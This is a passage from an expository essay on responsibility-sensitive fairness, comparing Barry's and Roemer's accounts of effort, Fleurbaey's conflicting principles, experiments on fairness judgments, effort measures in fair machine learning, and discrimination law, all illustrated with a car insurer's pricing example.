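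A simple model shows when to expect this. Let $C$ be circumstance, $E$ effort and $Y$ the outcome, and suppose that

$$Y = a + bC + dE, \qquad E = m + kC + u,$$

where $u$ is the part of effort that has nothing to do with circumstance. Barry would count all of $dE$ as effort. Roemer would count only $du$ as effort and move $dkC$ over to circumstance. The views therefore differ by $dkC$, which is small if circumstance has little influence on effort ($k$ is near zero) or if effort has little influence on the outcome ($d$ is near zero).

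Neither is true of the insurer's customers. Shift work adds 8 night trips a month, and each trip adds 10 to the expected cost. The variance of expected cost across all drivers is 5,800. We can split this variance among the components by assigning each one its covariance with total expected cost.

| | Share due to circumstance | Share due to effort |
|---|---|---|
| Barry: effort is the number of night trips | 36% | 64% |
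| Roemer: effort is the difference from the type's average | 84% | 16% |

From the same data, an insurer that followed Barry could report that most of the differences between its customers reflect their own conduct, while one that followed Roemer would have to report that most of them reflect shift work. The French finding is good evidence about health in that survey, but designers shouldn't rely on it where a job or a neighbourhood strongly affects the conduct they record.

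### Why compensation and natural reward conflict

Even after the insurer has settled what counts as effort, it may be unable to do everything a luck egalitarian would want. Fleurbaey distinguished two principles that both seem to follow from holding people responsible for effort but not for circumstance. *Compensation* requires that people who make equal efforts end up with equal outcomes. *Natural reward* requires that people in equal circumstances receive equal transfers, so there is no redistribution between people who differ only in effort.

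A small example proves that the principles can conflict. Let circumstance $c$ and effort $e$ each be either 1 or 3, let a person's outcome be $c \times e$, and let $t(c,e)$ be the transfer she receives, which is negative if she pays. Compensation requires, at each level of effort,

$$1 \cdot e + t(1,e) = 3 \cdot e + t(3,e), \quad \text{so} \quad t(1,e) - t(3,e) = 2e.$$

The unlucky must therefore receive 2 more than the lucky when effort is 1, and 6 more when effort is 3. Natural reward requires $t(1,1) = t(1,3)$ and $t(3,1) = t(3,3)$, which makes the gap between the unlucky and the lucky the same at both levels of effort. The gap can't be both 2 and 6, so no set of transfers satisfies both principles.

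Fleurbaey and François Maniquet developed compromises, two of which Roemer and Trannoy describe. *Conditional equality* means choosing a reference level of effort and setting transfers so that everybody would end up equal if they all made that effort. *Egalitarian equivalence* means choosing a reference circumstance and making each person as well off as she would be if everybody were in that circumstance and received the same transfer. The table applies them to four people, one of each kind, using 1 as the reference for both and keeping the total at 16.

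| Circumstance | Effort | Outcome before transfers | Conditional equality | Egalitarian equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 8 | 5 |

Conditional equality satisfies natural reward, because both unlucky people receive 1 and both lucky people pay 1. But the two people who made an effort of 3 end up with 4 and 8, which violates compensation. Egalitarian equivalence satisfies compensation, because people who made the same effort end up with the same amount. But one lucky person pays nothing and the other pays 4 only because she worked harder, which violates natural reward.

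Changing the reference circumstance to 3 would raise the reward for working harder from 2 to 6, because egalitarian equivalence would then leave the people who made little effort with 1 each and the others with 7 each. Luck egalitarianism does not determine which reward is right. Roemer and Trannoy think that equality of opportunity contains no theory of how much reward effort deserves. They also object to natural reward because it can treat whatever the market pays as neutral, even though markets depend on property rights that the state enforces.

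The conflict disappears if circumstance and effort are added instead of multiplied. If the outcome is $c + e$, lucky people are 2 ahead of unlucky people at either level of effort, so taking 1 from each lucky person and giving 1 to each unlucky person satisfies both principles. In general, the principles are compatible when a circumstance makes the same difference to the outcome at every level of effort.

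The insurer's cost formula is additive, since worse roads add 60 to a shift worker's cost however often she drives at night. The difference between the transfers to shift workers and day workers that satisfies both of Fleurbaey's principles is 60 if effort means the number of night trips, and 140 if it means the difference from the type's average. Barry and Roemer would therefore disagree about which of these figures to use. Roemer and Trannoy warn that people who use Fleurbaey's framework may make this choice without noticing, by counting observed conduct as effort and forgetting that circumstances influenced it.

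In practice, a bad road probably makes each trip more dangerous, so the harm it does depends on how often someone drives. Suppose a night trip cost 10 on good roads and 15 on bad ones, with no fixed charge for the roads. A shift worker would then cost 20 more than a day worker if both made 4 night trips, and 60 more if both made 12. The insurer would have to choose between charging equally careful drivers the same price and giving every shift worker the same discount.

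### What people reward

Philosophers have argued for both actual and comparable choices, and researchers have asked the public to judge between them. Roemer and Trannoy discuss a study by Erik Schokkaert and Kurt Devooght, who gave first-year university students in Belgium, Burkina Faso and Indonesia short stories about two people with different incomes. In one story, hard-working Elizabeth earned more than easy-going Catherine, and no cause was given for their attitudes to work. In another, the attitudes came from their upbringing. Someone who agreed with Roemer would redistribute more in the second story. Most of the Belgian and Indonesian students wanted no redistribution in either, though most of the Belgians wanted full compensation for a difference in innate talent. The students from Burkina Faso reached no majority on any story. The study surveyed only students, and its questions were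 hypothetical.

*Shallow Meritocracy* (Andre, 2025) used real money and a much larger sample, about 9,000 US respondents across a series of experiments. Andre first hired online workers to look up email addresses. A lottery set each worker's pay at either 50 or 10 cents per task, and workers could do as many tasks as they liked. He then paired a high-rate worker with a low-rate one and asked a member of the public (a "spectator") to divide the pair's earnings as she thought fair. The main experiment had 653 spectators.

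In the control condition, the workers did not learn their rates until they had finished, so both workers in a pair chose how much to do with the same expectations. In the treatment condition, they knew their rates from the start, and averaged 16.8 tasks at the high rate and 5.0 at the low one. Spectators in both conditions judged the same seven divisions of work, such as 35 tasks by one worker and 15 by the other, along with the pair's real one. They did not know which was real, and Andre carried out the decisions of 100 spectators chosen at random. A spectator who cared about comparable choices should have been more generous to the low-paid worker in the treatment condition, because the low rate had discouraged that worker.

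Spectators were not more generous. Without any redistribution, the low-paid worker would have received 31.9% of the money on average. Spectators gave him 44.1% in the control condition and 43.6% in the treatment condition. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −1.8 to 0.8 percentage points, so any compensation for the discouragement was less than one percentage point. Andre found the same in a version where both workers happened to get the same rate, and in another where they chose between half an hour of work and half an hour of leisure. Across the three studies combined, the estimated effect was 0.0, with an interval from −0.7 to 0.7. This is unusually strong evidence of no effect, at least for small sums and strangers.

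Andre then looked for the reason and found that spectators had neither underestimated the influence of the piece rate nor simply forgotten about it. They guessed that workers would do 3.46 times as many tasks at the high rate as at the low rate, close to the true figure of 3.33. When Andre made spectators read about the effect just before they divided the money, they still gave the low-paid worker only 43.5% of it.

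In a further experiment with 945 spectators, new workers committed in advance to a number of tasks at each rate, and only then learned which rate they would get. Andre could therefore tell some spectators that, at the higher rate, the low-paid worker would have done as much as his partner, and others that he would have done no more than he did. The low-paid worker's share was 9.7 percentage points higher in the first case, almost double. Spectators who received no information treated him about the same as those who were told he would have done no more. Andre calls this a "burden of the doubt", which falls on disadvantaged people because they can hardly ever prove what they would have done.

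Even with that proof, spectators disagreed. Andre fitted a model in which each spectator follows one of four views of fairness, with some random error.

| View | Estimated share of spectators |
|---|---|
| Reward what each worker actually did | 40% |
| Reward what each would have done in comparable circumstances | 28% |
| Leave the earnings as they are | 16% |
| Divide the money equally | 15% |

The percentages depend on the assumption that there are only these four views. But when Andre asked 197 other people to explain their decisions in their own words, the pattern was similar, with 52% arguing from actual choices and 21% from comparable ones.

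An insurer can learn from these experiments what its customers are likely to accept. Many will not object if a shift worker pays for all her night trips, but some will change their minds if they see good evidence that she would have driven less in another job. Public opinion also has a formal role in Roemer's theory, since each society draws up its own list of circumstances. Andre's spectators treated the piece rate as a circumstance, because they moved money to make up for its effect on pay. But most of them would not also correct for its effect on effort, which is the correction that separates Roemer from Barry. Survey respondents could therefore supply the list that Roemer's theory needs and still reject how the theory uses it.

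Counting opinions cannot show whether Barry or Roemer is right. The spectators who knew what a worker would have done had every relevant fact, so their disagreement was about what he deserved. Some spectators who rewarded actual effort in the main experiment would have sided with Roemer if they had known more, so that experiment should not be treated as a vote for Barry. Spectators also gave more weight to comparable choices when one worker had selfishly taken the high rate for himself, and when they were sharing out an unexpected bonus instead of reallocating earnings.

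In one of Andre's stories, a white employee and a black employee could both work for a promotion, but their boss was known to be racist and had never promoted anyone who was not white. The black employee did not try, and the white employee won the promotion and a $10,000 bonus. Of the people who judged this story, 81% said the circumstances were unfair, yet 96% said it was fair that the two employees' different choices led to different outcomes. Other respondents, asked to divide the bonus, gave the black employee 14% of it on average, and about twice as much if they knew he would have worked just as hard under a fair boss.

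## Measuring effort from records of behaviour

Andre knew what his low-paid workers would have done at the higher rate because he had asked them to commit to it in advance. An insurer has only a record of what each customer did, and has to use it to calculate her effort separately from her circumstances. Researchers have tried comparing a person with others in the same circumstances, with her own past, and with the standard she would have to meet to get a better decision. These comparisons need different data and can lead to opposite conclusions about the same driver.

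### Rank among people in the same circumstances

Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models*, turned Roemer's ranking within types into a condition that a predictive model can meet or fail. They divide a person's attributes into those she is accountable for and the rest, $z$, which define her type. The benefit $u$ that a model $h$ gives her is what she actually gets minus what her accountable attributes merit. Her rank $\pi$ is her position within her type on that second quantity. The model is fair if, for every rank and every pair of types $z$ and $z'$,

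$$F^h(u \mid z, \pi) = F^h(u \mid z', \pi),$$

where $F^h$ is the distribution of benefit. People at the same rank must have the same chance of any given benefit, whatever their type.

In one example, an employer treats years of education as effort and gender as circumstance. Alice and Bob have 5 years each, Anna has 3 and Ben has 7. If the employer compares years directly, Alice and Bob should have the same prospects. If it compares ranks within each gender, Alice and Ben both come first and should have the same prospects, as should Anna and Bob, who both come second. Bob may then get a worse job than Alice even though they studied for equally long.

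The condition is manageable when a model sorts people into two classes and the employer treats the predicted class as the person's effort, because there are then only two ranks. A salary or premium can have infinitely many ranks, and usually no model is best at all of them. Heidari and colleagues therefore settled for maximising the average benefit of the worst-off type while keeping the prediction error below a limit. This is easy to compute, but averaging over a whole type removes the distinction between ranks. Suppose a model gives careful day workers a benefit of 8 and careless ones 2, but gives careful shift workers 2 and careless ones 8. Both types average 5, so the model scores higher on the simplified measure than one that gives everybody 4. Roemer's rule takes the benefit of the worst-placed type at each rank before averaging, so the first model scores only 2 and the second is better.

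### How finely to define the types

Ranking people within types requires deciding how many types to use. If there are too few, people with different circumstances share a type, and the differences between them count as effort.

Suppose half of the insurer's shift workers live near a night bus and average 10 night trips a month, while the other half have no bus and average 14. The overall average is still 12, and the overall standard deviation is still 3 if the standard deviation within each half is about 2.2. A woman with no bus makes 13 trips a month. About 62% of all shift workers make fewer, so she looks slightly careless. If the type is narrowed to shift workers without a bus, only about 33% make fewer trips than she does, and she looks careful.

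The obvious remedy is to add more circumstances, but the types soon run out of people. Brunori, Hufe and Mahler (2023), in *The roots of inequality*, point out that ten circumstances with three possible values each would produce 59,049 types. An insurer with 10,000 customers would have most of those types empty and many customers alone in theirs. A customer who is alone has nobody to be ranked against, and her own conduct is the average for her type, so none of it counts as effort. More generally, if the true variance of conduct inside a type is $\sigma^2$ and the type has $n$ members, the variance around their own average will come out at about

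$$\sigma^2\left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right).$$

With two people in a type, half of the variation due to effort is counted as circumstance, and with ten people, a tenth is.

Economists meet the same trade-off when they estimate inequality of opportunity, the part of income inequality that people's circumstances predict. Including too few circumstances makes the estimate too low, and including too many makes it too high. Brunori and colleagues let an algorithm choose the types. It tests whether each circumstance is related to income, splits the population on the one with the strongest relationship, and repeats the process within each part until no relationship is significant at the 1% level, after correcting for the number of tests. Using survey data from 31 European countries, they found that some standard methods overestimated inequality of opportunity in the Nordic countries and underestimated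 it in Germany and France. *Debiased Machine Learning U-statistics* (2022) also found more overfitting in smaller samples, which helps to explain why its estimates for Scandinavian countries needed large corrections.

An insurer could use the algorithm, but it should split drivers by their night trips rather than their claims, because a rank depends on how conduct differs between types. It should also expect the algorithm to miss small groups. If twenty customers drive at night to look after a disabled parent, the algorithm's test may fail to detect a real difference in their driving, and those trips would then be treated as careless. A designer who knows about such a group has good reason to make it a separate type, even though its ranks will be imprecise.

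The period a record covers also matters. *Locally Robust Inference with Outcomes Predicted by Machine Learning* (Escanciano and Puerta-Cuartas, 2026) uses a Spanish survey that records one year of income for people of different ages. It uses machine learning to estimate how income changes with age in each type, and adjusts for it. This lowered estimated inequality of opportunity by 10% to 14%, to about 9% of income inequality. But treating the adjusted incomes as real observations would have overstated inequality of opportunity by up to 15%. A year of driving records has the same weakness, since it may cover a bad year for one customer and a good year for another. An estimated correction also introduces its own errors.

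### Change over time

Two people with identical CVs may have had to work very differently hard for them. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Effort-aware Fairness*, think that a fairness measure should take account of this, and they borrow a definition from physics, where force is mass times acceleration:

$$\text{effort} = m \cdot \sigma(A), \qquad \sigma(A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-A}}.$$

Here $m$, which they call inertia, stands for disadvantages outside the person's control. $A$ is the average acceleration of her total income to date, and $\sigma$ maps it to the range from 0 to 1. For arrests they use $1-\sigma(A)$, so that a falling number of arrests counts as more effort. They use running totals because annual income can decelerate while still rising, as when it goes from 60,000 to 90,000 to 100,000 dollars. The acceleration of the running total is the yearly change in income, which stays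 positive in this example.

This measure needs several years of records for each person but uses less of them than it appears to. With incomes $x_1$ to $x_4$ over four years, the average acceleration is $(x_4 - x_2)/2$, so income in the first and third years does not affect it. Somebody whose income doubled between the first year and the second and then stayed level gets the same $A$ as somebody whose income never changed.

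Nguyen and colleagues ran a pre-registered experiment with 149 US graduates to see whether people care about trends. Participants saw charts of either arrests or household income over four years. They rated how much pairs of people differed in trend, in total and overall, and then gave each person a fair risk score.

| Correlation with | Arrests: trend | Arrests: total | Income: trend | Income: total |
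|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall difference between the pair | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| Difference in fair risk scores | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Trends clearly mattered more to participants than totals. But they may have been judging risk rather than effort, since a person whose arrests are falling is also a lower risk. The charts contained nothing about childhood disadvantage, so the experiment tested only the acceleration half of the definition.

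The inertia half was difficult to apply to real data. The researchers linked four years of a Federal Reserve survey for 704 households, but the survey did not record childhood poverty. They used race as a stand-in, dividing each racial group's child poverty rate by the highest group's rate. This sets $m$ at 1 for Black respondents and a third for white respondents, whether they grew up poor or rich. A white household can never score above 0.33, however fast its income rises, while a Black household with a level income scores 0.5. Even if the Black household's income fell by 6,900 dollars a year, it would score higher than any white household.

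The team then compared three models that predicted whether a household would carry an unpaid credit card balance. A model's fairness score fell for each pair of households whose predicted risks differed by more than their efforts and total incomes did. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, scored 0.91, logistic regression 0.88 and XGBoost, another method based on trees, 0.80. A model that gave everyone the same risk would score a perfect 1, so uninformative predictions can score well. Logistic regression was the most accurate of the three, at 72%, compared with 66% for the random forest.

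They also compared average predicted risks for men and women within bands of similar effort. The random forest looked almost equal overall, but it was among the least equal models for effort scores between 0.4 and 0.6. White and Asian respondents cannot score that high under the formula, so this gap concerns only the remaining households.

Measuring change has two drawbacks for the insurer. A driver who cuts her night trips from 16 to 12 gets credit, while one who has always made 4 gets none. And if a hospital moves a nurse from night shifts to day shifts, her night trips may fall from 12 to 4 without her having decided anything.

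### The distance to a better decision

Lenders often tell rejected applicants what to improve. Fang, Chen and Ansell (2026), in *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions*, define effort as the cheapest set of changes that would get the applicant approved:

$$c^*(x) = \min_{\delta} \lVert \delta \rVert_W \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(x+\delta) \ge \tau.$$

The applicant has attributes $x$ and changes them by $\delta$. The model $h$ predicts her chance of repaying, $\tau$ is the cut-off, and the weights $W$ measure how hard each attribute is to change. Attributes she can't change get a very large weight. *Effort parity* holds when rejected applicants have the same average $c^*$ in each protected group.

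Changing one attribute can also change others. An applicant who earns more automatically lowers her ratio of debt to income, so it would be wrong to count both changes as effort. *Causal effort parity* counts only the changes she makes directly and uses a causal diagram, a graph of which attributes affect which others, to work out the changes that follow.

Fang and colleagues tested both versions on 9,195 US mortgages from 2018, of which 3,794 went to women. The default rate was 6.9% for women and 6.8% for men. All these borrowers had received their loans, so the researchers treated those the model rated as risky as if a lender had rejected them. Even when the model approved men and women at nearly equal rates, the rejected women were on average further from approval than the rejected men.

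They then trained the model with a penalty on the effort gap. The table shows how the penalty affected the gap, the model's ability to rank repayers above defaulters (AUC, where 0.5 is guessing), and the lender's risk-adjusted return.

| Penalty | Fall in effort gap | AUC | Risk-adjusted return |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.724 | 0.115 |
| Attributes change separately, strongest penalty | 60% | 0.722 | 0.103 |
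| Causal, weakest penalty | 91% | 0.669 | 0.037 |
| Causal, stronger penalty | 99% | 0.665 | 0.036 |

The 91% figure probably overstates how effective the causal version is. In this kind of model, the causal measure divides everyone's effort by the same number, which depends on how much weight the model gives to attributes with knock-on effects. Training can raise that number and so shrink the absolute gap between women and men without narrowing the relative gap. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between the two groups' efforts, which is unaffected by such rescaling, fell only from 0.126 to 0.108. The 60% reduction is more convincing because the same distance fell from 0.126 to 0.066, although both starting figures varied a good deal across the five runs.

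The results also depend on the weights, which the researchers chose. For one rejected applicant earning 92,000 dollars, they list five plans, all of which include finding a co-borrower. One plan needs about 7,000 dollars of extra income and another about 99,000. These two plans differ in other ways too. Their measured efforts are nearly equal, at 0.1587 and 0.1602, though few applicants would think them equally hard.

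Fang and colleagues warn that an effort gap is not in itself evidence of unfair treatment, because one group's rejected applicants may be further from the cut-off for reasons that affect repayment. They treat the gap as a reason to ask whether the lender could reduce the burden without seriously weakening its assessment of risk. Another reason for caution is that the average covers only rejected people. If three rejected women need efforts of 1, 2 and 6, their average is 3. If the lender then approves the first woman, the average rises to 4, although no woman is worse off.

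### Why the measures disagree

The measures give different results because they measure different things. Suppose the insurer offers a discount to anyone who makes at most 8 night trips a month.

| Driver | Trips last year | Trips now | Share of own type who make more | Change | Cut needed for discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift worker A | 9 | 9 | 84% | 0 | 1 |
| Shift worker B | 16 | 12 | 50% | −4 | 4 |
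| Day worker C | 10 | 9 | 5% | −1 | 1 |

A is the most careful for her situation, B has improved most, and A and C are equally close to the discount. Of the three measures, rank is closest to what Roemer meant by responsibility. Change matters if the insurer wants to reward improvement, and distance matters if it wants to know whether its rules leave people a realistic way to get a lower price.

Distance is a poor measure of how hard someone has already tried. Nguyen and colleagues object that it changes whenever the lender changes its model, whereas a person's past effort does not. It is also undefined for people who have already succeeded. But a rank is a poor measure of how much more someone can do, since A could be in the top sixth of shift workers and still be unable to give up one more trip.

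### What a missing circumstance does to the figures

Let $N$ be a driver's night trips, $\mu$ her type's average, and $U$ a circumstance the insurer has left out, with average $\bar{U}$ in her type. If each unit of $U$ adds $h$ trips, then

$$N - \mu = h(U - \bar{U}) + e,$$

where $e$ is the part that really is her own doing. The insurer sees only the left-hand side and treats all of it as $e$. Its error is $h(U-\bar{U})$, which is zero for everyone only if the circumstance has no effect on conduct or is the same for everybody in the type. Otherwise the insurer underrates some people's effort and overrates others'.

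For the shift workers without a night bus, the error is 2 trips. At 10 per trip, each pays 20 a year too much because of where they live, and each shift worker with a bus pays 20 too little. These errors cancel out within the type, so a check of averages would not find them, but they inflate the share of variance attributed to effort. By Roemer's method, effort explained 16% of the variance in expected cost, and the figure falls to 12% once bus access counts as a circumstance. Brunori and colleagues treat their own estimates of inequality of opportunity as lower bounds for this reason, and say that no method of choosing types can make up for missing data on circumstances.

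Measuring change removes the effect of circumstances that stay the same. If the lack of a bus adds the same number of trips every year, its effect cancels out when the insurer subtracts last year's trips from this year's. But if the bus route closes between the two years, everyone who relied on it appears to have become careless. Distance measures can be wrong because of their weights. In the mortgage tests, the weights were set as if extra income were equally hard for every applicant to earn, so a mother who can't work longer hours because she has no childcare would look closer to approval than she is.

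## What discrimination law says about conduct that tracks a protected trait

A lender that rejected a mother because she couldn't work longer hours without childcare would be penalising her for a circumstance, which is reason enough for a luck egalitarian to object. To win in court, though, the mother would usually have to connect the lender's rule with a protected trait, such as her sex.

### Direct and indirect discrimination

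*Direct discrimination* means treating someone less favourably because of a protected trait. An insurer would do this if it added 50 dollars to the premium of every customer from an ethnic minority. *Indirect discrimination* means applying a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without justification. A charge for each night trip might qualify if minority customers work nights more often than others. The nearest American equivalents are *disparate treatment* and *disparate impact*.

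Direct discrimination in UK law is only roughly equivalent to disparate treatment in US law. In *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (2025), Sargeant and Magnusson explain that a UK claimant can prove direct discrimination without proving intent, and that a good motive is no defence. In the United States, disparate treatment requires either intent or an explicit classification by the trait. In *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024), Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues point out that most scholars have therefore assumed that a developer can avoid disparate treatment by leaving protected traits out of the model. Under European law, leaving them out does not guarantee that a developer avoids direct discrimination.

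The US Supreme Court created the disparate-impact doctrine in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Duke Power ran a power station in North Carolina where Black employees had worked only in the lowest-paid department. To work in any other department, new employees needed a high school diploma and, later, also had to pass two aptitude tests. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men, and the Court noted that Black residents had long received an inferior education in segregated schools. A model's designer might well still label a diploma as effort, because it takes years of attendance and study. White employees without diplomas, hired before the rule, were doing the better jobs satisfactorily. The Court held that the company had to show that its requirements were related to job performance, and that a lack of discriminatory intent did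 not excuse it.

The European Court of Justice applied a similar test in *Bilka-Kaufhaus v Weber von Hartz* (1986). A German department store gave part-time employees a pension only if they had worked full time for at least 15 years out of 20. A sales assistant who did not qualify because she had switched to part-time work argued that the rule disadvantaged women, who were more likely to work part time because they looked after children. The Court held that if the rule affected far more women than men, the store had to show that the rule met a real business need and was suitable and necessary for meeting it. The store said it wanted to discourage part-time work because part-timers tended to refuse to work late afternoons and Saturdays. The Court left the German courts to decide whether this reason met the test.

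To apply the test to the car insurer, suppose that 60% of its shift workers and 20% of its day workers belong to an ethnic minority. Three-quarters of its minority customers are then shift workers, compared with a third of its other customers. A court would take the following steps.

1. *A neutral criterion.* The claimant identifies the rule. Here it is the price formula, which applies to everyone and does not mention ethnicity.
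2. *A particular disadvantage.* She shows that minority customers do worse under the rule. They pay 245 on average, while other customers pay 187. She doesn't have to show that every minority customer pays more.
3. *Justification.* The insurer shows that the rule serves a legitimate aim, such as collecting enough to cover claims.
4. *A less harmful alternative.* The court considers whether the insurer could achieve the same aim with less harm to the group.

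In the UK and the EU, the last step is part of deciding whether the rule is proportionate. In US employment law, the employer's defence is *business necessity*, a term researchers have borrowed for the causal paths a model may keep. Even if the employer proves this defence, an employee can still win by identifying an effective alternative that the employer refuses to adopt.

| Price formula | Average shift worker | Average day worker | Average minority customer | Average other customer |
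|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full expected cost | 280 | 140 | 245 | 187 |
| Night trips charged, cost of bad roads shared | 250 | 170 | 230 | 197 |
| Same price for all | 210 | 210 | 210 | 210 |

A claimant would do best to propose the middle formula. It cuts the gap between the two ethnic groups from 58 to 33 and still brings in enough money. The average day worker, who would cancel his policy at a flat 210, would keep it at 170. The insurer could reply that it would still lose him to a competitor charging 140, and would be left with the shift workers and too little income. To judge this reply, the court would need evidence about the market, but not about whether anybody chose to work nights.

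UK courts have no fixed threshold for how large the disadvantage must be. Sargeant and Magnusson add that, since 2024, a person outside the protected group can also claim if the rule puts her at the same disadvantage. A white shift worker might therefore be able to sue alongside her minority colleagues.

### Whether choice is an answer

The sales assistant in *Bilka* had chosen to move to part-time work, and the European Court did not treat that choice as defeating her claim. Employers and governments have often argued that such a choice should defeat a claim.

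In *EEOC v. Sears, Roebuck* (1988), the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US employment discrimination law, accused Sears of keeping women out of commission sales, which paid better than its other sales jobs. The agency relied mainly on statistics and called no women to testify that Sears had turned them down. Sears replied that fewer women wanted the work because the income was less certain, the selling was more competitive and the goods were often things like car parts and fencing. A federal appeals court upheld a judgment for Sears, accepting that the EEOC's statistics were unreliable because the agency had assumed that men and women were equally interested in the jobs.

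*Sears* was mainly a case about intentional discrimination, so the company used lack of interest as an innocent explanation for the numbers. The decision does not establish that an employer need not justify a neutral rule just because the people it disadvantages made a choice. The legal scholar Vicki Schultz objected that courts which accept this defence treat women's interests as fixed before the women deal with the employer. If a company presents a job as men's work, fewer women will apply, and the company can then cite their lack of interest. The Black employee in Andre's story, who did not try for a promotion under a racist boss, was in a similar position.

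In *Fraser v. Canada* (2020), Canada's Supreme Court rejected the lower courts' view that three women in the Royal Canadian Mounted Police had lost pension credit because of their own choice. The women had joined a job-sharing scheme because they found it hard to combine full-time work with looking after their children. Officers who took unpaid leave or were suspended could later pay to receive full pension credit for the time they missed, but job-sharers could not do the same for the hours they gave up. From 2010 to 2014, every officer in the scheme was a woman, and most had joined it to care for children.

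Six of the nine judges disagreed. Justice Rosalie Abella wrote for them that a rule can discriminate even when it disadvantages people through choices they made, and that women's larger share of childcare had shaped this choice. Two of the dissenting judges thought that the lower pensions reflected the hours worked, and that the pension plan did not cause families to divide childcare as they do. The third thought the rule disadvantaged people who care for children, a group that includes men, and so did not draw a distinction based on sex.

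The majority's reasoning is closer to Roemer's view than to Barry's, because the majority looked at the circumstances behind the women's decision as well as the decision itself. But the women were asking only for an option that other officers already had, and they would have had to pay for the extra credit. The case also concerned the government's duties under the Canadian constitution. A private insurer could argue that its own case is different on both grounds.

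In *Essop v. Home Office* (2017), nobody could explain why a test disadvantaged minority and older candidates. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, required civil servants to pass this general skills test before applying for promotion to certain grades. Minority candidates passed at about 40% of the rate of white candidates, and candidates aged 35 or over at about 37% of the rate of younger ones. The Home Office argued that the claimants had to show why their groups did worse. The UK Supreme Court disagreed, holding that they had to show that the test caused the disadvantage, but not why it did.

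An employer can still defeat an individual claim by showing that the person failed for a reason of their own. Lady Hale, who gave the judgment, mentioned candidates who do not prepare or who turn up at the wrong time. Personal responsibility therefore still matters, but the employer has to prove it, whereas Andre's spectators put that burden on the low-paid worker.

Under *Essop*, a minority shift worker suing the insurer would not have to explain why minority customers make more night trips than other customers. But the insurer could probably defeat a claim from a minority day worker who drives on 15 nights a month for fun, because his price is unrelated to the disadvantage his group suffers.

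### Conduct that courts treat as the trait itself

Some conduct is so closely tied to a protected trait that penalising it is direct discrimination, even if nobody mentions the trait. The standard British case is *James v Eastleigh*, about a council swimming pool that let people in free once they reached the state pension age. That age was then 60 for women and 65 for men, so men aged 60 to 64 had to pay and women of the same age did not. As Weerts and colleagues explain, UK courts look for an exact correspondence, which means that everyone the rule disadvantages must have the protected trait. The rule need not disadvantage everyone with the trait. At the pool, men under 60 or over 64 were treated the same as women of their age.

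The European Court of Justice has been less strict. Its 2021 *WABE* judgment held that an employer's ban on all visible signs of political, philosophical or religious belief was not direct discrimination, since anybody may have a belief. But a ban on only large, conspicuous signs could be direct discrimination, because some religions require a head covering. A woman who wears a headscarf does so deliberately and may be glad to. On Dworkin's test she would seem to be responsible for any disadvantage that follows, yet the law gives her its strongest protection.

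Weerts and colleagues divide the legal question into two parts. *Proxy capacity* concerns whether a feature is inextricably linked to the protected trait. *Proxy use* concerns whether the model relies on the feature enough for it to significantly influence the person's worse result. They infer from the cases that a strong correlation is not enough to establish proxy capacity and that courts want something closer to a deterministic connection. A woman would not be pregnant but for her sex, yet even that kind of connection may not be enough to establish proxy use. In a British case, an employer dismissed a woman after her relationship with her manager broke down. The tribunal accepted that the relationship was the reason for the dismissal and treated her sex as part of the background.

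To show how a developer might look for such features, Weerts and colleagues examined a 1994 US dataset of 48,842 people. Among those recorded as husbands, 19,715 were male and one was female. Among those recorded as wives, 2,328 were female and three were male. A court would almost certainly find an inextricable link between these categories and sex, because the words refer to sex. All 23 people from Laos were recorded as Asian or Pacific Islander, but Weerts and colleagues doubt that this would persuade a court, because the number is small and the European Court has held that a person's country of birth does not alone establish their ethnic origin.

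Two features that are each weak evidence of a trait can together form a proxy for it. If a boys' school began to admit girls in 1990, having attended it reveals little about a person's sex, but a former pupil who is over 60 must be male. A learning algorithm can find such combinations without anybody noticing. They are also hard to search for, because a developer who tests thousands of combinations will find some that match a trait by chance.

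Night driving falls far short of this standard. About 56% of the insurer's customers who make more than eight night trips would belong to an ethnic minority, compared with 40% of all its customers. A claimant would have to argue indirect discrimination, which the insurer could try to justify. Dialect comes closer to the standard, but courts would probably treat it the same way because people of several ethnic origins may speak the same dialect.

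### Real differences and mistaken ones

Sargeant and Magnusson illustrate how the law treats prediction with a Finnish tribunal's decision about a man who had applied for credit while shopping online. The lender's score depended on his sex, first language, age and place of residence, and he would have got the credit if he had been a woman. The lender awarded points to each group according to how many of its members had bad credit records, and never asked about his income.

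The tribunal accepted that checking creditworthiness was a legitimate aim, but held that the lender should have looked at the applicant's own income, assets and credit history instead of relying solely on how other people had behaved. It banned the practice and threatened a fine. The decision supports using a person's conduct instead of her group's average, much as Eidelson would recommend, but it does not address conduct that circumstances have shaped.

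Sargeant and Magnusson express the law in terms of decision theory. An organisation chooses the action $a$ that maximises its expected benefit,

$$a^{*} = \arg\max_a \sum_y u(y,a)\,p(y \mid x),$$

where $u(y,a)$ is the value to the organisation of taking action $a$ when the outcome is $y$, and $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability of that outcome for a person with attributes $x$. Discrimination can enter through $u$, for instance if a lender would give up some profit to avoid customers of a particular religion. It can also enter through the prediction. Nobody knows the true probabilities, so the organisation uses a model with an error $\epsilon$, the predicted probability minus the true one. Sargeant and Magnusson propose *conditional estimation parity*:

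$$E[\epsilon \mid x_p, x_l] = E[\epsilon \mid x_l],$$

where $x_p$ is the protected trait and $x_l$ the legitimate features. Among people with the same legitimate features, the model should not make larger errors, on average, against one protected group than another.

The car insurer example shows what this condition can require when it is applied to costs instead of probabilities. Suppose the insurer deletes the shift-work column and charges 210 to everyone who makes eight night trips. That is the average cost for drivers who make eight trips, but the shift workers among them cost 240 and the day workers cost 180. Three-quarters of the minority drivers in this band are shift workers, so their average cost is 225 and the insurer undercharges them by 15 on average. It overcharges the other drivers by an average of 10. The model therefore fails the condition. The insurer could fix this by putting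 shift work back into the formula, but minority drivers would then pay more on average.

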